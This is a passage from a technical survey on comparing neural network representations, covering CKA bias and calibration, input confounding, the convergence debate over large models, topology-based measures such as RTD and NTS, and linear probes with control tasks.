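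The made-up layer has only four prompts, so we can compare it with a copy of itself under all 24 possible orders of the copy's prompts. Four orders, including the original, give a CKA of 1, because swapping the Python function with the poem, for example, doesn't change the Gram matrix. Sixteen orders give 0.30 and the other four give 0.22, so the average over all 24 is 0.41. Because one order in six gives a perfect score, four prompts are too few to show that two layers are related, however high the score. Debiased CKA averages exactly 0 over the same 24 orders, but individual scores still vary widely, with eight orders giving 1 and the other sixteen giving −0.5.

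Shuffling rows individually assumes that they are independent. Tokens from the same text resemble one another, so shuffles used to compare tokens need to preserve the grouping by text.

Comparing a score with the baseline can also show only that the score isn't an accident of sample size, not whether fine-tuning has changed the model a little or a lot. The baseline represents no relationship at all, and a fine-tuned copy of a model will almost always score well above it.

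Searching for matching layers can also bias a score upward. Researchers who don't know which layers correspond often compute the score for every pair and report the highest, and the highest of many chance scores tends to be larger than the highest of a few. In simulations with random data, the best CKA was higher for two models with 128 layers each (16,384 pairs) than for two models with two layers each (four pairs). Calibrating each pair separately before taking the maximum didn't solve the problem. To account for the search, researchers have to shuffle the inputs in the same way for all layers, record the best score for each shuffle, and use those best scores to set the threshold.

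### Similarity already present in the inputs

Two networks can get a high similarity score on the same inputs without having learned anything in common. Two photographs of a ship at sea have similar pixels, so the early layers of almost any network will place them close together. The Gram matrices of two unrelated networks therefore both resemble the Gram matrix of the raw images, which makes them resemble each other.

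In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) showed this with the image classifier ResNet-18. They made two random networks by adding heavy noise to every weight of a trained one, and compared their first layers on 20 images. The CKA score was 0.99, compared with 0.95 for the trained network and a copy fine-tuned on similar images.

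Their solution is to subtract the part of each Gram matrix that the inputs can predict. If K₀ is the Gram matrix of the raw inputs, the adjusted matrix is

K′ = K − aK₀, where a = Σᵢⱼ K₀ᵢⱼKᵢⱼ / Σᵢⱼ K₀ᵢⱼ²

The adjustment linearly regresses K on K₀ and keeps only the residuals. The adjusted matrix can have negative eigenvalues, which a Gram matrix never has, so Cui and colleagues remove them and rescale the rest before computing CKA. For RSA, they adjust the distance tables in the same way but without correcting eigenvalues. The adjustment lowered the random networks' score to 0.43 and the trained and fine-tuned networks' score to 0.72, which reversed their order. With only 20 images, finite-sample bias may also have contributed to the original scores.

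In a larger test, Cui and colleagues examined whether the measures could distinguish 50 pairs of trained networks from 50 pairs of random ones. One network in each trained pair had learned from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and the other from a smaller collection. They counted how many trained pairs scored above the range typical of random pairs. The adjustment raised this share, averaged over the network's blocks of layers, from 24% to 50% for CKA and from 2% to 25% for RSA. In the third and fourth blocks, ordinary CKA identified none of the trained pairs, while adjusted CKA identified all of them. Neither version identified any in the deepest blocks, possibly because the two collections contain different kinds of object.

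A permutation baseline doesn't correct for confounding by the inputs. Shuffling the rows breaks every link between the two models, including the link created by their shared inputs, so two random networks given the same photographs can score far above the shuffled baseline. A researcher may need a correction for the inputs as well as the permutation baseline.

The regression can also remove too much, because it discards any input structure that the network has learned to preserve. The adjusted score is therefore better for studying what training added than for measuring how closely two representations match overall.

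### Do large models converge?

A recent dispute shows how much these corrections can matter. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that neural networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable. They reported that better language models had representations more similar to those of image models, both by CKA and by measures based on nearest neighbours.

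Larger models tend to be wider and deeper, and Huh and colleagues reported the best score over all layers, so chance could produce some of this trend. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* repeats the comparison with a permutation baseline that includes the search over layers. It compares 12 language models with 17 image models, or 204 model pairs, on 1,024 pairs of images and texts. Some of the models have as many as eight units per input.

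The table shows the correlation between a language model's capability and its similarity to the image models. Mutual nearest neighbours is the average share of an input's ten nearest neighbours that are the same in both models. Its chance score is 10/1,023, or about 0.01, regardless of width.

| Measure | Raw scores | Calibrated scores |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with an RBF kernel | 0.83 | 0.35 |
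| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |

(The Procrustes figures come from a subset of 48 pairs.)

After calibration, similarity still grows with capability when measured by nearest neighbours, but the trend is much weaker for the other measures. Debiased CKA still had a correlation of 0.65 before calibration, which suggests that the search over layers produced much of the trend that remained after the correction for width. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* concludes that models converge on which inputs are close to each other but not on the distances between them, and calls this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. The claim about distances may be too strong, since correlations of 0.35 to 0.45 remain for three of the measures. All 204 pairs also scored significantly above chance on both kinds of measure,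 so the dispute is only over whether similarity grows with capability.

In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) object that the comparison changes two things at once. Nearest-neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. To separate the two, they built a measure that is meant to be global but ignores exact distances. For each model, it connects all the inputs by the shortest possible network of links, a minimum spanning tree, and then counts how many links two models share. With the same calibration and the same 204 pairs, agreement on the links also increased with capability, and it closely followed nearest-neighbour overlap across the pairs, with a rank correlation of 0.968.

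They then made both measures stricter by giving a shared link less weight if the two models disagree about its length:

weight = exp(−|log(length in model 1) − log(length in model 2)| / t)

Each length is measured relative to a typical large distance in its model. If a link's lengths differ by 10%, its weight is 0.91 at t = 1, 0.39 at t = 0.1 and almost 0 at t = 0.01. At these values of t, the nearest-neighbour score was 86%, 39% and 6% of its original level, and the spanning-tree score was 83%, 35% and 5.5%. A stricter rule is bound to lower the scores, but the upward trend with capability also flattened, which is more informative. You et al. conclude that models converge on which inputs are related, at both local and global scale, and much less on the distances between them.

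The evidence for the global part of that conclusion is weaker than it looks. A minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, so at least half of its links are local. That may explain why the two scores are so closely related. In both re-examinations, though, neighbour relationships converge, and exact distances converge much less, if at all.

*From Plato to Aristotle*, a reply from October 2026, argues that calibrating the maximum over layers can itself remove the CKA trend. Suppose, for example, that two models have one pair of layers with a CKA of 0.50 and a chance threshold of 0.10, and another pair that scores 0.45 purely by chance. The first pair alone would have a calibrated score of 0.44. Searching over both pairs raises the threshold to at least 0.45 and lowers the calibrated score to 0.09 or less. The correction validly tests whether the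 best score could be due to chance, but it can hide a real similarity. *From Plato to Aristotle* therefore treats global convergence as an open question.

Nearest-neighbour overlap also depends on sample size. Another paper in the dispute, *Back into Plato's Cave*, found that the overlap drops sharply on larger sets of inputs. *From Plato to Aristotle* attributes this at least partly to keeping the number of neighbours fixed. The ten nearest neighbours are the closest 0.01% of 100,000 inputs, compared with about 1% of 1,024, so the overlap on the larger set measures agreement over much shorter distances.

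Alignment can also vary for reasons that have little to do with how good a model is. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, trained identical networks on separate noisy datasets and measured how well neighbours in one network predicted neighbours in another. For a simple linear network, they derived the correlation ρ between two trained copies. If α is the number of training examples divided by the number of input dimensions, and S is the ratio of signal to noise, then

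ρ = S / (S + 1/(α − 1)) for α > 1

ρ = αS / (S + 1/(1 − α)) for α < 1

Less noise always increases alignment, but more training data can reduce it. With S = 1, the correlation is 0.17 at α = 0.5, falls to 0 as α approaches 1, and then rises to 0.50 at α = 2 and 0.80 at α = 5. The low point is near the interpolation threshold, where the network has just enough parameters to fit its training data exactly. Umar and Laio found the same pattern in nonlinear networks, and networks that generalised better weren't always more aligned. The drop in alignment reflects a real difference between the networks, so correcting the score for chance wouldn't remove it.

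### Which inputs to compare

*A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (Khaous and Wisniewski, 2026) argues that the choice of inputs matters more than the choice of measure. Most studies can't test such a claim because nobody knows the right answer. Khaous and Wisniewski used vowels, whose arrangement phoneticians have measured for over 70 years. The two lowest resonances of the vocal tract give each vowel a position on a plane, and software can estimate that position from a recording without using any of the models under test.

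The study took recordings in 15 languages and averaged each model's activations over all instances of a vowel. It then used RSA to compare the distances between vowels in the model with the distances on the plane. The 27 representations included pretrained speech and audio models, simple frequency measurements that involve no learning, and networks with random weights. The pretrained models had a median score of 0.90, about 0.05 higher than the frequency measurements, at 0.85. The median for the random networks was 0.50.

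Khaous and Wisniewski tested how much this kind of gap depends on which vowels are chosen. They made 500 random selections of five vowels from the 28 English vowel categories in their data, and used each to compare a pretrained model, HuBERT-large, with a set of 40 frequency measurements. The average gap was 0.0545 in favour of HuBERT, but the gaps from two selections differed by 0.146 on average, so one analyst could easily find a large advantage for HuBERT where another found none. Limiting the selections to those about as spread out as the vowels of real languages reduced the variation by only about a fifth.

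The number of vowels barely affected the average gap, which stayed between 0.054 and 0.059, but it greatly affected the reliability of a single comparison. The standard deviation across selections fell from 0.144 with five vowels to 0.047 with 12 and 0.023 with 20. Five vowels provide only ten distances, so a rank correlation based on them is bound to be noisy. Sets this small do occur in practice, as Spanish has only five vowels in these data. Selections of 20 vowels out of 28 also overlap heavily, which makes their results more alike.

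Khaous and Wisniewski also found that RSA, linear CKA and Procrustes ranked all 27 representations in nearly the same order, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.97. Much of this agreement came from easy distinctions, such as telling trained networks from random ones. Without the random networks and an image model, the correlations for the remaining 16 representations fell to between 0.78 and 0.91.

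The title's claim holds better for the size of a gap than for the order of the models. The table compares how those 16 representations rank on English vowels.

| What changes | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| The vowels, 20 in each selection | 0.92 |
| The vowels, 14 in each selection | 0.84 |
| The measure, from RSA to Procrustes | 0.64 |
| The vowels, 5 in each selection | 0.31 |

With 14 or more vowels, switching the measure disturbed the ranking more than switching the vowels did. Only the smallest selections reversed this.

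Grouping the inputs differently or discarding some of them also affects the comparison. When Khaous and Wisniewski merged the 28 English vowels into 12 broader categories, every score rose, but the six weakest representations gained 0.12 on average and the six strongest only 0.03. The lead of a strong pretrained model over its random counterparts shrank from 0.317 to 0.224. In Polish, the only language where the frequency measurements were ahead, discarding recordings shorter than 100 milliseconds reduced their lead from 0.047 to 0.002.

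### Picking the best layer

The vowel study also measured how much a model gains from being scored at its best layer. HuBERT-large has 25 sets of activations, while the frequency measurements have only one, so taking the highest score gives HuBERT an advantage even if none of its layers is really better. Khaous and Wisniewski estimated this advantage by comparing the models at a fixed relative depth instead. It was about 0.026, or 46% of the median reported gap of 0.056. The pretrained models stayed ahead, but by a much smaller margin.

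In a test with images, the choice of layer determined whether any trained vision model beat raw pixels. The images were computer-generated shapes, so the correct arrangement was known exactly. Raw pixels scored 0.693. At their best layers, three trained models scored 0.629, 0.649 and 0.731, so one beat raw pixels. At a fixed relative depth, the trained models scored 0.448, 0.466 and 0.605, all below raw pixels. Using a fixed depth can make the comparison unfair, because different models may do similar processing at different depths. But choosing the best of several layers can raise a model's score by chance, so a researcher who reports only the best layer should give the simple baseline as many tries or correct for the search.

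These sizes may not carry over to other settings. The results on selecting and merging vowels come from English alone, and Khaous and Wisniewski repeated only the layer test outside speech. Their reference is itself a measurement, so they would not notice a consistent error in estimating the resonances. The results on merging apply only where each row combines many inputs, as it does for a vowel. In most comparisons of language models, each row is a single prompt or token, so there is nothing to merge. Researchers still have to decide which prompts to include, for example how many should be harmful and how many harmless.

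## Measures based on neighbourhoods and topology

CKA and Procrustes distance depend on the sizes of all the distances between inputs, and the largest distances count most. Other measures depend only on which inputs lie close together, or on how the inputs join into clusters as we allow longer links between them. These measures can show no change where CKA shows a large one, but they can miss changes in distance that matter.

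### Nearest-neighbour overlap

Nearest-neighbour overlap compares each input's k closest inputs in one model with its k closest in the other. Jaccard similarity and the mutual nearest neighbours score from the convergence dispute both measure this overlap, but Jaccard gives lower values for the same lists. If two lists of ten share eight inputs, the mutual nearest neighbours score is 0.80 and Jaccard similarity is 8/12, or 0.67.

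The only parameter is k. At k = 1, a tiny movement that swaps an input's two closest neighbours changes that input's score from 1 to 0. If k is one less than the number of inputs, every list contains all the other inputs and the score is always 1.

The right value of k between these extremes depends on the inputs. Suppose a safety team compares two models on 40 questions, each worded in five ways. With k = 4, the overlap mainly measures whether the five versions of each question stay together. It could be close to 1 even if the harmful questions had moved in among the harmless ones.

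### Clusters, loops and barcodes

Persistent homology uses every scale instead of just one. The method raises a distance threshold gradually from 0, linking two inputs as soon as the threshold reaches the distance between them. Inputs connected by links form a cluster. Whenever three inputs are all linked to one another, the method fills in the triangle between them. A loop is a ring of links around a gap that no filled triangles cover.

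In the made-up layer, the lock and the bread are 2.83 apart, the Python function and the poem are 8.49 apart, and every other pair is 4.47 apart. The lock and the bread merge at 2.83, and the other two prompts join them at 4.47. No loop forms, because the new links immediately complete two triangles. If the lock-and-bread component were as large as the other one, the prompts would form a square with sides of 6. All four would join at 6 and form a loop, which the diagonals would fill in at 8.49.

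A barcode records each feature as a bar from the threshold where it appears to the threshold where it disappears. The square has three bars from 0 to 6 for the mergers and one from 6 to 8.49 for the loop. The merging distances are also the lengths of the links in the minimum spanning tree, the shortest network that connects all the inputs.

A barcode doesn't record which inputs merged. If the poem and the lock swapped places, the poem would be next to the bread, but the barcode would be the same. Comparing two models on the same inputs therefore requires a method that keeps track of each input.

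### Representation Topology Divergence

Barannikov, Trofimov and colleagues (2022), in *Representation Topology Divergence*, introduced such a method, known as RTD. It works as follows, with the default settings that Klabunde and colleagues list:

1. Choose 500 inputs at random and compute the distances between them in each model.
2. Divide each model's distances by their 90th percentile, to put the two models on a similar scale.
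3. Make a combined table with the smaller of the two distances for each pair. In this table, two inputs are linked as soon as either model links them.
4. Compute a barcode of the differences between the first model and the combined table. If two clusters merge at 0.3 in the combined table but at 0.8 in the first model, the barcode has a bar of length 0.5. Differences in loops produce bars too.
5. Add up the lengths of the bars, repeat the calculation with the models swapped, and average the two totals.
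6. Repeat all of this for ten random sets of inputs and average the results.

RTD is 0 for equivalent representations and has no upper limit. It ignores rotation and uniform scaling.

Tulchinskii, Voronkova and colleagues (2025), in *RTD-Lite*, left out the loops to make the calculation faster. They proved that the total length of the remaining bars is a difference between two minimum spanning trees. If T is the total length of a tree and A and B are the rescaled distance tables, then

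RTD-lite(A, B) = T(A) − T(min(A, B))

The result depends on which model comes first. Wang and Hu (2026), in *Symmetric Divergence and Normalized Similarity*, found a gap of 13.1 between the two directions of full RTD when they compared one cluster of points with the same points split into two clusters. Their symmetric version, SRTD, compares the smaller distances with the larger ones, so a single calculation is enough. Its lighter form is

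SRTD-lite = T(max(A, B)) − T(min(A, B))

Both totals tend to grow with the number of inputs, so Wang and Hu also propose normalised topological similarity (NTS), a score from −1 to 1. For every pair of inputs linked in at least one model's minimum spanning tree, they record the threshold at which the pair first belongs to the same cluster in each model. NTS is the Spearman correlation between the two lists of thresholds. A stricter version, NTS-E, uses the distances between the paired inputs instead.

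NTS depends only on the order in which inputs merge. In one of Wang and Hu's examples, two arrangements of points have a CKA of about 0.68 but an NTS of 1. The drawback is that NTS can miss large changes in distance. When the lock-and-bread component of the made-up layer shrinks to a tenth of its size, the merging distances go from 2.83, 4.47 and 4.47 to 0.28, 4.24 and 4.24. The order is the same, so NTS is 1 even though the lock and the bread now almost coincide.

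### Two groups that move apart

Suppose we have six prompts, three harmful and three harmless. Any two prompts in the same group are 10 apart, and any two in different groups are 11 apart. Fine-tuning then increases the distance between groups to 50 and leaves the distances within each group unchanged.

Each prompt's two nearest neighbours are still the other members of its group, so the overlap at k = 2 is 1. CKA falls to 0.65 because the direction that separates the groups now accounts for almost all the variance.

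RTD-lite depends on whether we rescale the distances. Without rescaling, the links in the original tree total 51 (four of 10 and one of 11), and those in the new tree total 90. The smaller of each pair of old and new distances is always the original one, so the tree built from the smaller distances also totals 51. RTD-lite is therefore 90 − 51 = 39 in one direction and 51 − 51 = 0 in the other. The 39 comes from a single bar that runs from the old merging distance of 11 to the new one of 50.

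The usual rescaling divides the original distances by 11 and the new ones by 50, because most pairs are in different groups. The groups now merge at 1 in both models, so that bar disappears. But the distance within a group falls from 0.91 to 0.20, which produces four new bars. RTD-lite becomes 2.84 in one direction and 0 in the other. The barcode therefore shows two groups becoming tighter, although they actually kept their size and moved apart.

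| Measure | Score after the groups move apart | Score for no change |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour overlap, k = 2 | 1.00 | 1 |
| NTS | 1.00 | 1 |
| RSA | 1.00 | 1 |
| Procrustes overlap | 0.72 | 1 |
| Linear CKA | 0.65 | 1 |
| RTD-lite without rescaling, average of both directions | 19.5 | 0 |
| RTD-lite with rescaling, average of both directions | 1.42 | 0 |

(RSA is 1 because each model has only two different distances, and the same pairs have the larger one in both.)

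The longer merging distance can still show after rescaling. If only one of 100 prompts moved far away, just 2% of the pairwise distances would grow, so the 90th percentile would hardly change and RTD would have one very long bar.

Islam, Liu and Sarkar (2025), in *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment*, found the same split between measures when they adapted the two-cube experiment. As the clouds moved apart, the scores from CKA and RTD fell (with RTD converted so that a high value gives a low similarity score), while measures based on nearest neighbours settled at higher values. RTD's result surprised them, and they suggest that combining many scales can smooth away local structure. The six-prompt example points to rescaling as another possible cause.

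Both results are correct. An overlap of 1 means that each group has kept its members, but it would not show a nearly fivefold increase in the distance between harmful and harmless prompts.

### Does RTD predict disagreement better than CKA?

The main evidence for RTD comes from its developers, Barannikov and colleagues, who measured how well it tracked disagreement between image classifiers' predictions. With VGG-11, the correlation was 0.976 for RTD and 0.818 for CKA. With ResNet-20, it was 0.971 for RTD and 0.924 for CKA. *Normalized Space Alignment* (Ebadulla and Singh, 2024) repeats the conclusion that RTD tracks disagreement better. But *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (Ballester, Casacuberta and Escalera, 2023), a survey, cautions that the link needs to be tested in more experiments.

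Later tests on the ReSi benchmark don't support a general advantage. Islam and colleagues used it to compare measures on seven image classifier designs. For each design, ReSi has ten networks that differ only in their random seed, which makes 45 pairs. The table gives the correlation between each measure and how often the two networks in a pair predict different classes. MKA is Islam and colleagues' own measure, described below.

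| Design | RTD | Linear CKA | Jaccard similarity | MKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| ResNet-34 | −0.20 | 0.08 | 0.47 | 0.08 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| VGG-11 | −0.16 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| VGG-19 | −0.28 | −0.24 | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| ViT-L/32 | −0.17 | −0.02 | −0.18 | −0.13 |
| Average | −0.05 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

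RTD is clearly better than CKA only for ResNet-101, and none of the four measures predicts disagreement well. Networks that differ only in their seed may all disagree by similar amounts, which leaves little variation for a measure to predict. Barannikov and colleagues' correlations may have been higher partly because their pairs of networks varied more.

On language models, ReSi compares the full output probabilities. Khandait and Gerken list benchmark scores for BERT of 0.33 for RTD, 0.48 for CKA and 0.54 for Jaccard similarity. For SmolLM2, the scores are 0.27, 0.52 and 0.24. CKA outperforms RTD on both models, while Jaccard similarity outperforms CKA on BERT but does much worse on SmolLM2.

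RTD does better on some other tasks. In one of ReSi's tests of whether a measure can separate groups of differently trained networks, RTD scored 1.00 for VGG-19 and 0.95 for ViT-B/32, while linear CKA scored 0.77 and 0.57. For ViT-L/32, however, RTD scored 0.44 and linear CKA scored 0.89.

RTD also performs well on the shapes its developers designed to test it. One test arranges 500 points in five concentric rings and gradually merges the rings into one. Islam and colleagues, who were promoting a rival measure, confirmed that RTD tracks this change closely and that CKA does not. But in a test that splits one cluster into two to twelve clusters, RTD-lite fell as the number of clusters grew, while full RTD rose. Tulchinskii and colleagues' explanation is that many clusters arranged in a circle start to resemble a single cluster again. Wang and Hu treat the reversal as a defect and report that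 SRTD-lite and NTS don't have it.

### Thresholds, weighted neighbours and random walks

Several measures fall between comparing all the distances and using only a list of neighbours. Lin and Kriegeskorte (2024), in *The Topology and Geometry of Neural Representations*, adapted RSA by choosing a lower threshold l and an upper threshold u. They replace each distance d with

0 if d ≤ l, (d − l)/(u − l) if l < d < u, 1 if d ≥ u

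The lower threshold, l, removes variation among small distances, which may be measurement noise. The upper threshold, u, removes variation among large distances, because moving two inputs further apart makes little difference once they are easy to distinguish. Setting l to 0 and u to the largest distance gives ordinary RSA, and bringing the thresholds together keeps only the information about whether two inputs are neighbours.

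Lin and Kriegeskorte tested whether topological RSA could match a network layer to the same layer in networks with other random seeds, and a brain region to the same region in other people. They report that it distinguished layers and regions well and was robust to noise and individual differences. The lower threshold needs care in a safety comparison because it can hide changes. With l = 3 in the made-up layer, the lock and the bread already count as identical, so topological RSA could not detect them moving closer together.

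Islam and colleagues' measure, manifold-approximated kernel alignment (MKA), keeps only each input's k nearest neighbours and gives them the weights

exp(−(d − d₁)/σ)

Here d₁ is the distance to the nearest neighbour, and σ is a scale set separately for each input so that every input's weights add up to the same total. MKA then compares the two tables of weights much as CKA compares Gram matrices. An outlier can't dominate the score, because every input has the same total weight. The blocks of similar layers that Nguyen and colleagues traced to a few images mostly disappear from MKA's heatmaps.

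In Islam and colleagues' tests with artificial data, MKA was less sensitive to k than the other neighbour measures. On ReSi, MKA had the best average rank for image models, but CKA clearly did best for language models.

Khandait and Gerken's random-walk method, described earlier for combining layers, also has a single-layer version. It multiplies the layer's matrix of step probabilities by itself to describe a walk of t steps, which is meant to reveal structure at larger scales. For linear CKA, this simply gives the ordinary CKA score with each component's variance raised to the power t. The reason is that the matrix of step probabilities is a constant matrix plus a multiple of the centred Gram matrix G. The rows and columns of G sum to zero, so the products of G with the constant matrix vanish, and t steps give a constant matrix plus a multiple of Gᵗ.

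With t = 2, a component with ten times the singular value of another counts 100 million times as much, compared with 10,000 times in ordinary CKA. Longer walks therefore give small directions even less weight. On ReSi, the single-layer version performed similarly to CKA in most cases and sometimes worse. Its correlation with differences in BERT's outputs was 0.39, compared with 0.48 for CKA. Khandait and Gerken's gains on language models came from combining layers.

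### Recognising related language models

Wang and Hu also tested whether NTS can identify which language models are related. They compared the last token's activations at layer 6 in 17 models, using 1,000 question-and-answer pairs from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. CKA was above 0.8 for most pairs of models that didn't include a Llama model, even when the two came from different developers. NTS scores were more spread out.

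The measures disagreed most clearly about a DeepSeek-R1 model that DeepSeek made by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the outputs of its larger reasoning model. CKA between this model and the Qwen2.5 family was low, while NTS-E was high. Wang and Hu conclude that NTS detects a shared structure that survives such training. But this also means that NTS-E can stay high after training that changes a model's behaviour substantially, so it may be better at identifying a model's parent than at measuring how much the model has changed.

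SRTD-lite, which also uses minimum spanning trees, disagreed with NTS-E. It gave a divergence of 80 between the DeepSeek model and its parent, but only 47 between two unrelated models, InternLM2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. The longest bar was only 0.602 of the 80, so the total must have come from many smaller differences. This does not fit Wang and Hu's explanation that such results come from a few very long bars, although a single bar did dominate in another of their datasets.

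The bars can still be useful for diagnosis, because each one corresponds to particular inputs. The longest bar for the DeepSeek model and its parent involved two questions with the same answer, one about which relatives people can't marry in Canada and one about which relatives they can't marry in the UK.

Two choices limit the evidence for NTS. Wang and Hu used layer 6 because it separated the models best. They also standardised the activations to a common mean and spread, because NTS was otherwise unexpectedly low, especially for Llama models. This step depends on the orientation of the axes, so the full procedure is no longer invariant to rotation.

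### Computing time, noise and subsampling

Full RTD takes too much computation for large comparisons. Wang and Hu report that comparing the layers of a small image classifier would have taken several days even with 1,000 images, so they used 500. In Tulchinskii and colleagues' test on 50,000 images, full RTD ran out of memory, while RTD-lite took 3.75 minutes and CKA took 36 minutes. That comparison is unfair to linear CKA, which can be computed with a unit-by-unit formula that avoids building a table of 2.5 billion entries. When matching layers between networks with different seeds, RTD-lite and full RTD both found the right layer 98% of the time, compared with 96% for CKA.

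Using only 500 inputs at a time can hide rare cases. If one prompt in 500 concerns a particular danger, a typical subset contains one such prompt, too few for any measure to detect whether these prompts form a cluster. Random subsets may also make RTD's results harder to reproduce. In the ReSi test of differences in accuracy, Islam and colleagues report a correlation of 0.15 between RTD and those differences for VGG-11, while Khandait and Gerken report −0.19. The two papers report identical results for linear CKA, but different settings could also explain the gap for RTD.

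Merging distances are also sensitive to single inputs. If we add a seventh prompt halfway between the two groups that are 50 apart, both groups join it at about 25. One ambiguous prompt would therefore halve the distance at which harmful and harmless prompts merge.

### Effective dimension

Some studies describe each model with a single number and compare the numbers. A common choice is effective dimension, the number of components that share the variance, estimated by the participation ratio D introduced earlier. Computing D is fast and doesn't require the two models to process the same inputs.

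A change in D shows that the representation has changed by more than a rotation or uniform scaling. In the six-prompt example, D falls from 4.8 to 1.1 as the groups move apart. But two unrelated models can have the same D, because D depends only on the sizes of the components, not on what they represent.

D can stay the same when a representation changes a lot, as in the two cases used earlier to compare CCA and CKA. Replacing the small components (Case 1) and reversing the sizes (Case 2) both leave the variances at 100, 9 and 1. D is therefore 110²/10,082, or 1.20, before and after either change, but CKA is 0.99 in Case 1 and 0.03 in Case 2.

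Other single-model summaries have the same limitation, and they don't predict behaviour consistently. Uniformity difference was the best of ReSi's original 24 measures at predicting accuracy differences for BERT, but its correlation for SmolLM2 was −0.13.

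## What probes and causal tests show that similarity scores do not

A similarity score compares whole representations, but a safety question is often about one property, such as whether a model still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. A probe tests whether a simple classifier can read that property from the activations. A causal test changes some of the activations and measures the effect on the model's output.

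### How a probe works

Suppose we want to know whether a layer distinguishes questions about crime from other questions. We can train a probe in five steps:

1. Collect questions of both kinds and label each one.
2. Run the model on them and record the layer's activations, leaving the model's weights unchanged.
3. Divide the questions into a training set and a test set.
4. Fit a linear classifier to the training set. It multiplies each unit's activation by a weight, adds the results, and predicts "crime" if the total is above a threshold.
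5. Measure the classifier's accuracy on the test set.

The test set matters because a layer often has more units than there are training examples. With 1,152 units and 100 training questions, a linear classifier can fit almost any labelling of those questions, even a random one.

A probe can do well on the test set without reading the intended property. For example, it could learn that "walk" is a verb by memorising the word, even if the model doesn't represent the word's role in the sentence. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. As *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) explains, the researcher gives every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and relabels the whole text accordingly. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising words, because they have nothing to do with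 grammar. The selectivity of the probe is

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

If a probe scores 95% on the real labels and 90% on the random ones, its selectivity is only 5 points, and it could owe most of its accuracy to memorising words. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks that labelled parts of speech with similar accuracy, which is one reason to keep probes simple.

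However, low selectivity is hard to interpret. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that replaces the classifier with a prompt. The method scored about 94% on real part-of-speech labels and 74% on random ones, so it looked unselective, although other tests suggested otherwise. The paper questions the assumption that success on a control task must come from the probe. A representation that identifies each word also makes random word labels easy to learn.

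The control has to match the shortcut that a probe might take. For the crime questions, we could write each question in five ways, give each question a random label, and test the probe on unseen wordings. High accuracy would show that the probe can recognise individual questions. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controls for a different shortcut. Its probes predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will work when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could succeed by detecting a state's position. One control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so that only position can still predict the label. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the real probes beat this control by an average of 0.28 in a Llama model and 0.26 in a Qwen model.

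### Retrained probes and fixed probes

After fine-tuning, we can train a new probe on the new activations or keep using the old one. If A is the original model and B the fine-tuned one, the two methods measure different losses:

loss with a retrained probe = accuracy of A's probe on A − accuracy of B's probe on B

loss with a fixed probe = accuracy of A's probe on A − accuracy of A's probe on B

Rotating the made-up layer by 90 degrees breaks a fixed probe that checks whether unit 1 exceeds unit 2, just as it broke the next layer's refusal rule. A retrained probe can still identify the lock question by adding the two units instead of subtracting them. CKA is 1 and the retrained probe loses no accuracy, but any tool that uses the old coordinates, such as a monitor fitted to the original model, would fail.

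A network's output layer is also a fixed probe if training leaves it unchanged. *Mechanistic Evidence for Preserved-but-Misaligned Representations in Non-IID FedAvg* (2025) compares a network's accuracy with that of a new probe trained on its last hidden layer. If the new probe succeeds where the output layer fails, the hidden layer still contains the information but the output layer isn't using it effectively.

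### Available information may go unused

According to *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026), a linear probe measures whether information is linearly accessible, regardless of whether the network uses it. For example, a probe could perfectly separate harmful from harmless requests in a model that answers both.

Shkolnikov (2026) measured a gap of this kind in models that process images and text. When asked for the angles of the finger joints in a photograph, Qwen2.5-VL-3B was off by 20.0 degrees on average, even with three examples in the prompt. A linear probe on its activations was off by only 7.3 degrees. After light fine-tuning on 2,000 images, the model's written answers were off by 7.5 degrees. So the information was available before fine-tuning, but the model didn't express it when prompted. Part of the gap may come from the prompt, since three examples may not make clear how to measure the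 angles.

A failed probe doesn't prove that information is absent. Shkolnikov's probes normally used activations averaged over the whole image. On DINOv2, an image model, a probe of this kind predicted the angle of a person's head with an R² of 0.532. When the probe could give more weight to some parts of the image, R² rose to 0.892.

### Similarity scores as averages over readouts

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) showed in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* that several similarity scores measure how well the best linear probes on two models agree, averaged over many possible tasks.

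A task here is a list z of n target numbers, one for each input. A linear readout of the first model multiplies its centred activations X by a list of weights w, giving Xw. Choose the weights that maximise

zᵀXw − ½‖w‖²

The first term rewards readouts that match the targets, and the second penalises large weights. The best weights are w = Xᵀz, so the readout is XXᵀz, or Kz, where K is the Gram matrix. The second model's best readout is Lz. The agreement between the two readouts is their inner product, zᵀKLz. If the targets for different inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the average agreement over all tasks is

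Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ

This is the numerator of linear CKA. The denominator divides it by the agreement of each model's readouts with themselves.

If we penalise large readouts ‖Xw‖² instead of large weights, the same steps give mean squared CCA for models of equal width. Reading from a direction along which the activations vary little takes large weights, which only the CKA version penalises.

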